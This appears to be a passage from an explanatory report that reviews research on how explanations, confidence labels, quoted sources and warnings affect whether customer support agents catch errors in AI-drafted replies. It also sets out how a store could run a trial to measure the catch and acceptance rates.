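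The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so opening one could show that an answer was wrong. For the headphones draft, sources would help only if the software also showed passage B, which the draft does not cite. Sources also take time to read. When Theta was wrong, participants spent an average of 1.39 minutes on a question with sources alone and 0.89 minutes with neither sources nor an explanation. The extra half minute is longer than the roughly 24 seconds a support agent has for a whole message.

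### A support tool with seven explanations

*Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, early 2026) describes a prototype for customer support that displayed several kinds of explanation together. The researchers began with two workshops. In the first, 13 IT support agents and managers checked answers that an early version of ChatGPT had given to technical problems. They tried out the suggested steps and noted that the right steps depend on whether the customer is using a browser, an app or a phone. In the second, 12 customer service experts saw answers with additional information. They found sources and alternative answers useful but wanted more guidance on how to phrase their questions.

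The researchers then built a tool on 191 help articles, common questions and forum posts from a mobile phone provider. Eight experienced users of generative AI tried it in sessions of about 45 minutes, imagining problems with their own phones and thinking aloud.

| Feature | What it showed | What testers objected to |
|---|---|---|
| References | Links to sources | No text snippets, unclear types of source |
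| Source attribution | Phrases coloured by importance | Unexplained labels such as "mildly important" |
| Similar cases | The nearest cases in the database | Clutter and long texts |
| Recommended prompts | Three related questions | Too close to the original question |
| Critical information | Details that could change the answer | Repetition, unclear purpose |
| Confidence score | A number from 0 to 1 | Values that were nearly always high |
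| Chain of thought | Steps from the search to the answer | Vague steps |

The eight testers wanted most features to appear only when they clicked a button, and some asked for explanations of the explanations. They concentrated on the answer itself despite the other information around it. One said there was no time to look at the similar cases, even though no customer was waiting. None of the testers was a support agent, and Reinhard and colleagues did not measure whether any feature improved decisions, so their study is better evidence of what annoys people than of what helps them find errors.

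The confidence score illustrates a more serious problem. The software derived it from cosine similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning that search systems use to rank passages. A question about returning headphones closely matches an article about returns, so the headphones draft could get a high score even though its offer is wrong. One tester worried that high scores would encourage blind trust. Several suggested showing the score only when the system was uncertain, but that would not help if the score didn't measure uncertainty. "Search match" would be a more accurate label, though support agents could do little with that information.

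Testers also drew their own conclusions from the alternative answers. When these differed from the original, testers suspected that the original was wrong, which is sensible. When they all agreed, testers trusted the original more, which is risky because a model can repeat the same error every time.

### How often people open sources

Links take up little space, but many people never follow them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants opened no sources, while 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports similarly low rates of hovering over and clicking on references among 12 undergraduates asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering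 and 12% for clicking. The group was small, and cursor movements don't record everything a person reads. But checking accuracy was the students' task and they had no customers waiting, so support agents may follow links even less often.

People open more sources when somebody is watching. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people use ChatGPT on video calls while thinking aloud. Their rate of opening sources was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the main experiment. A company that tests its tool by sitting beside its staff could therefore greatly overestimate how often they will check sources.

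Asking staff may be no more reliable. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 961 said they checked answers at least some of the time. They may have meant other kinds of checking, such as a web search, and "some of the time" can mean very rarely.

Citations can reassure people who feel no need to open them. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) found this in a study of 20 people at a university using Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, thought a link looked dependable because it came from a health service. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to describe a training course with "thyme" in its name that taught people how to talk to someone in distress.

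In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants corrected 37.0% of Theta's wrong answers when they opened the sources and 24.2% when they didn't. Across all questions with sources, they took an average of 2.11 minutes when they opened them and 1.08 when they didn't. Some of the difference in accuracy may be because more careful people chose to click. Quoting a sentence from the source beside the draft would show every agent the same evidence and take only a few seconds to read. The eight chatbot users Warren and colleagues interviewed also tended to prefer excerpts to bare links, because an excerpt showed them exactly which part of the source the answer relied on. They preferred text that expands in place rather than opening in a pop-up window.

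### What people make of a confidence label

Warren and colleagues then tested several indicators of whether an answer is factual. Each of their 5,151 participants saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw no indicator, some saw only source icons, and the rest saw one of four designs that expressed high or low confidence: a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed.

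The researchers assigned high and low confidence labels independently of whether the answer was right, so the labels contained no information about accuracy. On a five-point scale, people still rated the accuracy of answers labeled high confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low confidence at 3.62. Their ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the arbitrary label influenced their judgment about as much as the actual quality of the answer did.

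All these effects were small, and ratings with an indicator often did not differ from ratings without one. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer detectably affected their trust. Support agents have to decide before they know whether a reply is right, so the ratings participants gave before learning this are more relevant to them. But participants were rating a screenshot, and their ratings may not predict what people send to customers.

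High confidence in a wrong answer was especially damaging to trust once the error came out, more so than low confidence in a right answer. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable.

Their interviews suggest another reason to avoid percentages. Some people took the number to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person believed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so they didn't need to check it. Several people switched between meanings during the same interview. A support agent who reads "85%" as "already checked" will behave very differently from one who expects three drafts in 20 to be wrong.

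### Reasons that persuade and reasons people avoid

A written reason can make people more likely to follow advice without improving their decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposed innovations, which produced 3,002 decisions. Some worked without AI, some saw only the AI system's recommendation, and others also saw a written justification for it. The justifications made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw the recommendation alone. Evaluators were more inclined to agree when a justification was persuasive and consistent across the criteria.

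*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the latest version of this research also found that explanations reduced productive overrides, in which evaluators rightly reject the AI system's advice. In the Lane paper, both groups with AI outperformed people working alone, but *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which discusses the later results, reports that only the group given recommendations without explanations did. It suggests withholding explanations when people screen proposals.

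Earlier versions indicate that the kind of criterion matters. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), evaluators followed advice with written reasons 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria. When the system advised rejecting a proposal on such criteria, evaluators who engaged more deeply with the advice also tended to agree with it more. On objective criteria, deeper engagement with advice to reject had the opposite effect. In the 2025 version, such engagement led to more overrides, especially when evaluators could read the reasons. A return period is objective, so support agents might scrutinize a reason that states it. Whether a loyal customer deserves an exception is subjective, so a fluent reason may simply persuade them.

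People may also choose not to see an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with help from an AI system that predicted the risk of default. When explanations showed that the system penalized women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

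A return policy raises fewer moral questions than discrimination in lending, so support agents may have less reason to avoid explanations. Their pay could still discourage them, since an agent whose bonus depends on short chats and happy customers gains little by opening an explanation that might cancel a refund. Chan's second experiment suggests that agents might overlook useful explanations even without such incentives. Participants undervalued explanations that would have improved their accuracy when combined with information only they had. Similarly, a support agent who has read about the opened box may not realize that the policy text behind a button would change what that detail means.

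In the 2026 study *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues found that an explanation can have good and bad effects at the same time. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI system advised everyone, and about half also saw how the car's features had affected the system's estimate. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the system made noticeable mistakes.

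Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer people giving up a correct judgment for the system's wrong one. But people who found the system transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice. The researchers measured these attitudes with a questionnaire, so the experiment cannot establish that the attitudes caused the extra errors. The result is still a reason to avoid phrases such as "Approved by policy check", which can encourage support agents to leave responsibility to the software.

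### Why cheap checks help

An older set of experiments suggests that explanations can still help, and that the deciding factor is how much effort checking takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), 731 people across five studies looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the system highlighted its route, since following a marked route takes much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were harder to read helped less.

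This account treats checking as a choice. A support agent has reason to check a draft if:

chance that the draft is wrong × time saved by catching the error > time needed to check

Suppose that catching an error saves the agent 120 seconds of dealing with the complaint later (an invented figure) and that 8% of drafts are wrong. Checking a draft is then worth up to 9.6 seconds of her time. If she needs 40 seconds to open the returns article and find the exception, the check isn't worthwhile. Reading a quoted nine-word rule takes about two seconds, so checking the draft that way is worthwhile.

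A warning changes how much time a check is worth. With the invented error probe from the previous section, 41% of flagged drafts were wrong, so checking one is worth 49 seconds, which is enough time to open the article. Of the unflagged drafts, 1.9% were wrong, so checking one is worth only 2.3 seconds. The formula assumes that a check always finds the error. It also counts only the support agent's time, but a wrong refund also costs the store money. She may therefore check less than her employer would like, even if she weighs her own interests perfectly.

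A support agent still has to find passage B to check the sentence "The customer is within the 30-day return period", whereas a marked route through a maze contains everything needed to see that it is wrong. A paragraph elaborating on the 30-day rule would take longer to read without making passage B easier to find.

A more recent experiment fits this account only weakly. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a blog post, describes a study by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. People caught 16.2% of an AI system's mistakes when it explained its answer in fluent prose, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. After revising their analysis in August 2026, Cohen and colleagues reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant. They also concluded that no kind of support works for every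 task.

### Four choices for the screen

**Shown at once or on request.** The testers of the seven-feature prototype wanted buttons, but the opening rates suggest that most people would not press them. This is another reason to show a conflict between the draft and the policy immediately. The model's stated reason, the full articles and the search record can stay behind a button.

**When to warn.** A warning is most useful when the software has a specific reason for doubt. Under the earlier scoring, rewriting a flagged draft is worthwhile on average if more than about one flag in 15 is correct (0.4 / 6). This assumes that support agents keep responding to warnings, but they would probably stop long before accuracy fell that low. The call center staff whom Qin and colleagues interviewed had largely stopped reading inaccurate emotion labels. The software should also not label the other drafts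 "High confidence" or "No problems found", because that would reassure support agents about errors the warning system missed.

**Quotation or link.** A quotation takes a few seconds to read and shows the words that matter, so it suits chat better than a link. The software should copy it exactly, because a paraphrase could drop a condition such as "unused" or "opened". Choosing the right passage matters even more, because passage B reveals the error in the headphones draft, while passage A would make the draft look better. A link beside the quotation is still useful for emails and difficult cases.

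In Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, many people who used ChatGPT took its explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. The wording of an explanation's heading can encourage or prevent this mistake.

| What the software did | Heading that claims too much | Accurate heading |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the model for a reason | "How the AI decided" | "Reason written by the AI" |
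| Found "30 days" in the cited article | "Verified" | "The cited article contains '30 days'" |
| Found a rule that seems to conflict with the draft | "This draft is wrong" | "Check the refund offer" |

### A panel for the headphones draft

The first column of this table shows the full text of a panel that the store could place above the headphones draft. The panel has 29 words, including the button. The customer's exact words are invented.

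| Text in the panel | Where it comes from | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check the refund offer. | A business rule or second model compares the draft with the articles found | The alarm may be false |
| Found, not cited: "Customers may return opened audio products within 14 days." | The search record and passage B | The software may pick the wrong passage, or the article may be out of date |
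| Customer wrote: "I opened the box." | A model selects the words, and code confirms that they appear in the message | The customer may have corrected this later |
| Delivered 20 days ago. | The order system | The delivery record may be wrong |
| See all articles | A button | The support agent may never press it |

The panel takes about seven seconds to read at 238 words per minute. Reading both the panel and a 60-word draft takes about 22 seconds, just within the average time for a message. An agent who reads 175 words per minute would need 31 seconds for both. The store could show her the eight-word version from earlier, "Opened audio: 14 days. Delivered 20 days ago.", though this no longer quotes the policy exactly.

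The order of the lines matters because many support agents will stop reading early. The first line identifies the part of the draft to check, and the second gives the rule the draft leaves out. The last two facts let the agent confirm that the rule applies without searching the conversation or opening the order. She can then remove the refund offer and explain the 14-day limit to the customer.

The panel leaves out passage A, because the draft already repeats its 30-day period. It also omits the attribution scores, because knowing that passage B made the draft slightly less likely would not help the support agent decide what to send. The model's stated reason is left out because it would take up space justifying the offer, and a percentage is left out because agents would wonder what it measured.

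A false alarm should take little of the support agent's time. If the customer had written "I haven't opened the box" and the software still flagged the refund, the agent would see those words directly below a rule about opened products and could dismiss the warning in seconds. If the software correctly raised no alarm, a shorter panel would be enough: "Cited: 'Customers may return unused items within 30 days.' Delivered 20 days ago."

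If the search never finds passage B, the software has no conflicting rule to quote and may not warn the agent. It can still show the sentence from passage A next to the customer's words, so that "unused items" and "I opened the box" appear together. An experienced agent might notice the mismatch and look for another rule, but a new one could easily miss it.

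## Measuring whether explanations improve agents' decisions

Nobody has tested the panel for the headphones draft. To find out whether it helps agents make better decisions, the store would have to compare the decisions they make with and without it. The figures companies usually collect, such as satisfaction scores and adoption rates, aren't enough to tell.

### Why ratings and adoption rates mislead

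People can prefer explanations that make them less likely to catch an AI's mistakes. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether photographed meals exceeded a certain fat content. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time, and explained it either by listing the ingredients it had recognized or by showing four similar meals. Of the 65 participants who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted them more. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar meals.

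In a second experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answer instead of giving their own. Most preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, and participants did equally well with both kinds of explanation. A test of how well staff can predict a model's output therefore can't replace a test of their own decisions.

Trust ratings can be misleading. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and noted that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. They also noted that the share of advice people accept doesn't show whether they were right to accept it.

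Suppose a store adds an explanation to each of 1,000 drafts, 80 of which are wrong, and its support agents respond as shown in this table (all the figures are invented).

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts accepted, out of 1,000 | 876 | 930 |
| Correct drafts accepted, out of 920 | 828 (90%) | 874 (95%) |
| Wrong drafts caught, out of 80 | 32 (40%) | 24 (30%) |
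| Right decisions, out of 1,000 | 860 | 898 |
| Average score per draft | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Adoption rises, and so does the share of right decisions. But eight more wrong replies reach customers, and the average score falls. (The scoring is the same as before: 1 point for sending a correct draft, −5 for sending a wrong one and 0.6 for writing a reply by hand.)

Overall accuracy can stay high even when agents miss wrong drafts, because correct drafts far outnumber wrong ones. A support agent who sent every draft unread would be right 92% of the time. The share of rejected drafts that were wrong is also a poor measure. In an example from *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a judge rejects only two answers, both wrong, and so scores 100% while missing nearly every error.

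### The two rates that matter

A store can avoid these problems by calculating one rate for correct drafts and another for wrong ones:

acceptance rate = (correct drafts sent with their meaning unchanged) / (all correct drafts)

catch rate = (wrong drafts corrected or rejected) / (all wrong drafts)

An explanation clearly improves decisions if it raises one rate without lowering the other. If one rises and the other falls, the store has to weigh the two kinds of error against each other, as in the table's scores.

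Edited drafts need to be judged by what the support agent changed. An agent who only adds a greeting to a correct draft has accepted it, while one who changes "30" to "14" in the headphones draft but leaves the refund offer in place has not caught the error.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows what separate rates can reveal. High school graduates received difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

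| Shown with the answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.7% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.9% |
| Full chain of thought | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% |

People had the same overall accuracy with the full chain of thought as with the two-sided arguments. But the chain mainly made them accept more answers, while the two-sided arguments also helped them reject wrong ones. Each percentage in the last two columns comes from fewer than 100 judgments, so the gain of about 6 points in rejecting wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose people who could not check the answers themselves, whereas a support agent can look up the policy.

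Besides these rates, the store should record time per reply and repeat contacts. Time per reply runs from when the draft appears until the support agent sends something, including any rewriting. Repeat contacts are the share of customers who come back with the same problem. The Alibaba experiment counted them for three days, but the store would need to count for longer for returns, because the headphones customer might be happy with the refund offer and not complain until the warehouse refuses the parcel two weeks later.

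### What meta-analyses lead a store to expect

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is a meta-analysis that combines 1,955 experimental results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI systems found the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by people. The paper reports each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

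People with AI did better than people alone, a medium-sized effect (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

In the invented example, having support agents review drafts is still better than sending every draft without review. Agents without the explanation make the right choice for 86% of drafts, while sending everything would be right for 92%. But the agents score 0.66 points per draft and sending everything scores 0.52, because a wrong reply lowers the score much more than an unnecessary rewrite does.

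How much explanations appear to help depends on what they are compared with. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when the AI system explained its output. This result is exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Haag (2026) separated the two in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* and found that explanations added little to advice alone. Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and that the type of explanation made no significant difference.

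Results in medicine are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. The headphones store should therefore plan for a small effect or none.

### Explanations with no content

An explanation may change people's behaviour simply because there is something to read. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which someone asked people at a library copier to let them go first. When the request was for five pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person said they were in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies",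 which told them nothing.

Eiband and colleagues then tried such a placebo explanation in a nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad. Four of the ten who saw a real explanation chose it, as did four of the ten who saw a placebo, which said the salad was best because the algorithm had calculated it. The groups were very small, but the result suggests that an empty explanation can lead people to overlook a fact they already know.

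*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment with chess puzzles, which found a difference in what people learned. During practice, an assistant recommended moves. One group also read useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Another read placebo explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third saw only the moves.

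During practice, the placebo group scored higher than the group with no explanations. On later puzzles without the assistant, the group with useful explanations averaged 0.129 on a score that rewards speed and few moves, compared with 0.102 for the placebo group and 0.110 for the group with no explanations. Only the difference between useful explanations and placebos was statistically significant. Satisfaction did not differ detectably between the groups, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in learning.

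In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check with language models, which judged forecasts of a household's electricity use with or without a written explanation. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. They did make the models more confident, but a placebo test showed that this came from the presence of text rather than its content. People may react differently.

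A placebo has to be as long as the real explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right from wrong. For the headphones panel, which has 29 words, this text would match:

"The system prepared this reply from the customer's message and the store's help articles. It searched those articles for information that could answer this customer's question. See all articles."

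All of this is true, but support agents already know it. The real panel is longer when it contains a warning, so the store should vary the placebo's length at random. If the longer placebo appeared only on suspicious drafts, agents could learn to treat it as a warning.

### Running the trial

The store could run the trial in this order:

1. It chooses the main comparison, the two rates and the length of the trial before it collects any data.
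2. It assigns support agents at random to see no explanation, the real panel or the placebo, with similar numbers of new and experienced staff in each group.
3. All three groups receive the same introduction to the tool and work as usual.
4. Experienced reviewers judge a random sample of the drafts against the policy and the order. They don't see the panel, the group or what the support agent sent.
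5. Reviewers then check whether each reply that went out still contained the error.
6. The store compares the two rates, time per reply and repeat contacts.

Comparing the real panel with the placebo measures the effect of the panel's content, and comparing the placebo with no explanation measures the effect of having extra text on the screen. The store also needs to compare the real panel with no explanation, because it is choosing between those two.

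The reviewers have to work independently of the support agents' edits because agents don't catch every wrong draft. If the store counted only edited drafts as wrong, it would record every missed error as a correct acceptance. Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly labeled 2% of the 920 correct drafts as errors, they would count about 98 wrong drafts instead of 80, and a true catch rate of 40% would look like 34%. A second reviewer should therefore check every draft that the first one marks as wrong.

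Random assignment has to be by support agent, not by draft. An agent who learns the 14-day rule from one panel will remember it when the next draft comes without one, which would make the panel look less useful than it is. Colleagues can still tell each other about the rule, so some of the problem remains.

How the tool is introduced to agents matters because expectations alone can change performance. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people worked better and faster when they believed an AI system was helping them, even though the system was fake and the researchers had told them it would perform poorly.

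### How many drafts the trial needs

Suppose that support agents catch 30% of wrong drafts with the placebo, and the store wants to detect a rise to 40% with the real panel. The store accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The number of wrong drafts needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353

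The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much the results vary randomly, and the last term is the square of the difference the store wants to detect.

This formula treats every draft as independent, but a careful support agent catches more errors than a careless one. Ten wrong drafts from one person therefore contain less information than ten from different people. If the correlation between drafts handled by the same agent is 0.05 and each agent receives ten wrong ones, the store has to multiply by:

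1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

Each group therefore needs about 512 wrong drafts, or 52 support agents. If 8% of drafts are wrong, each group has to handle 512 / 0.08 = 6,400 drafts. The table shows the results for fewer or more wrong drafts per agent.

| Wrong drafts per support agent | Wrong drafts per group | Support agents per group | All drafts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 424 | 85 | 5,300 |
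| 10 | 512 | 52 | 6,400 |
| 20 | 688 | 35 | 8,600 |
| 50 | 1,218 | 25 | 15,200 |

Adding support agents is more efficient than running the trial for longer. With 52 agents per group, each would handle about 125 drafts, which might take only a few days. Reviewing all 19,200 drafts from the three groups would take much longer, 320 hours at one minute per draft, which is about the fastest that staff made such judgments in the Airbnb pilot.

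Smaller effects require far more data. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would require about 200 support agents and 25,000 drafts per group. A better drafting model also increases the number of drafts needed. If only 2% of drafts were wrong, the original trial would need 25,600 drafts per group. Many companies could not run a trial of this size on live chats.

### Planting errors in training sessions

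A store could collect wrong drafts much faster by planting them, but any planted error that an agent missed in a live chat would reach a real customer. Training sessions avoid this risk. If the 52 agents in a group each worked through 40 saved cases, ten of them with wrong drafts, they would make 520 decisions on wrong drafts. The reviewers would have to judge the 40 cases only once.

Buçinca and colleagues used a similar design, with six planted errors among 24 questions. The store should take its errors from real drafts, because invented ones may be easier to spot. It should also give support agents several simulated chats at once, so that they are as rushed as usual.

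Training sessions can also show whether the draft changed an agent's mind. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people first gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could revise it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two measures for this design:

relative AI reliance = (times a person switched from a wrong answer to correct advice) / (all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice)

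relative self-reliance = (times a person kept a correct answer despite wrong advice) / (all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice)

If a support agent first decides to refuse the refund, then offers it after reading the headphones draft, the second measure would count this as a failure. In a live chat, writing down a decision before reading the draft would take up much of the time the draft saves. It may also make agents think harder than they normally would.

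Catch rates will probably be higher in training than in live work, because staff know they are being tested and a quarter of the drafts are wrong, compared with 8% in live work. The comparison between explanations is more likely to carry over to live work than the rates are, but the store should still confirm it with a smaller live trial.

After the session, the store should tell support agents which drafts were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 74 earlier studies and found that only ten told any participants the correct answers. When people saw explanations but got no such feedback, the person and AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), but the plausible range for this estimate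 includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the contrast.

### Testing the explanation separately

A successful trial doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, so the store also needs tests that don't involve support agents.

The tests depend on the claims in the panel. For "Found, not cited", code can check that the search returned the passage, that the draft did not cite it and that the quotation is exact. If the store also shows citations, engineers can repeat the planting test. They can check stated reasons by editing the customer's message.

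The store could save 200 cases for these tests and run them every month. It should also run them whenever the model, the prompt or the knowledge base changes, since any of these can affect how drafts are produced. The monthly run is necessary because a vendor may change a hosted model or its summaries without the store noticing. If 90% of cases normally pass, chance alone can move the result by about 4 percentage points in either direction, so a fall to 80% is cause for alarm, while a fall to 88% could easily be chance.

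The saved cases also need updating when the store's policies change. If the store extends the limit for opened audio products from 14 days to 21, the headphones customer becomes entitled to a refund, and a saved case with refusal as the expected answer would produce a false failure.

### Watching for failure after release

An explanation that works in a trial may stop working later if support agents get used to the panel or the model begins to make different errors. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies track how people's reliance changes over time, so a store has little research to guide it. The signs in this table would justify a closer look.

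| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Support agents accept drafts faster but catch no more errors | They no longer read the panel | The catch rate for each month since release |
| They send flagged drafts unchanged within seconds | Too many flags are false | The share of recent flags that were correct |
| They miss more errors in drafts without a flag | They take a missing flag as approval | Wrong drafts that the warning system missed |
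| They reject more correct drafts | The panel quotes rules that don't apply | The passages the software selected |
| Repeat contacts rise for one policy | An article has changed, or the search no longer finds it | Saved cases about that policy |

Some of these signs appear within days, because the software already records times, flags and edits. The catch rate takes longer to measure. If reviewers judge 200 random drafts a week and 8% are wrong, they find 16 errors a week. A catch rate of 40% based on 16 errors has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. After 13 weeks, with 208 errors, the margin is about 7 points.

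The store should also keep a small, randomly chosen group of support agents who work without the panel. If the catch rate falls in both groups, the model's errors have probably become harder to spot. If it falls only among agents who see the panel, the panel is the more likely cause.
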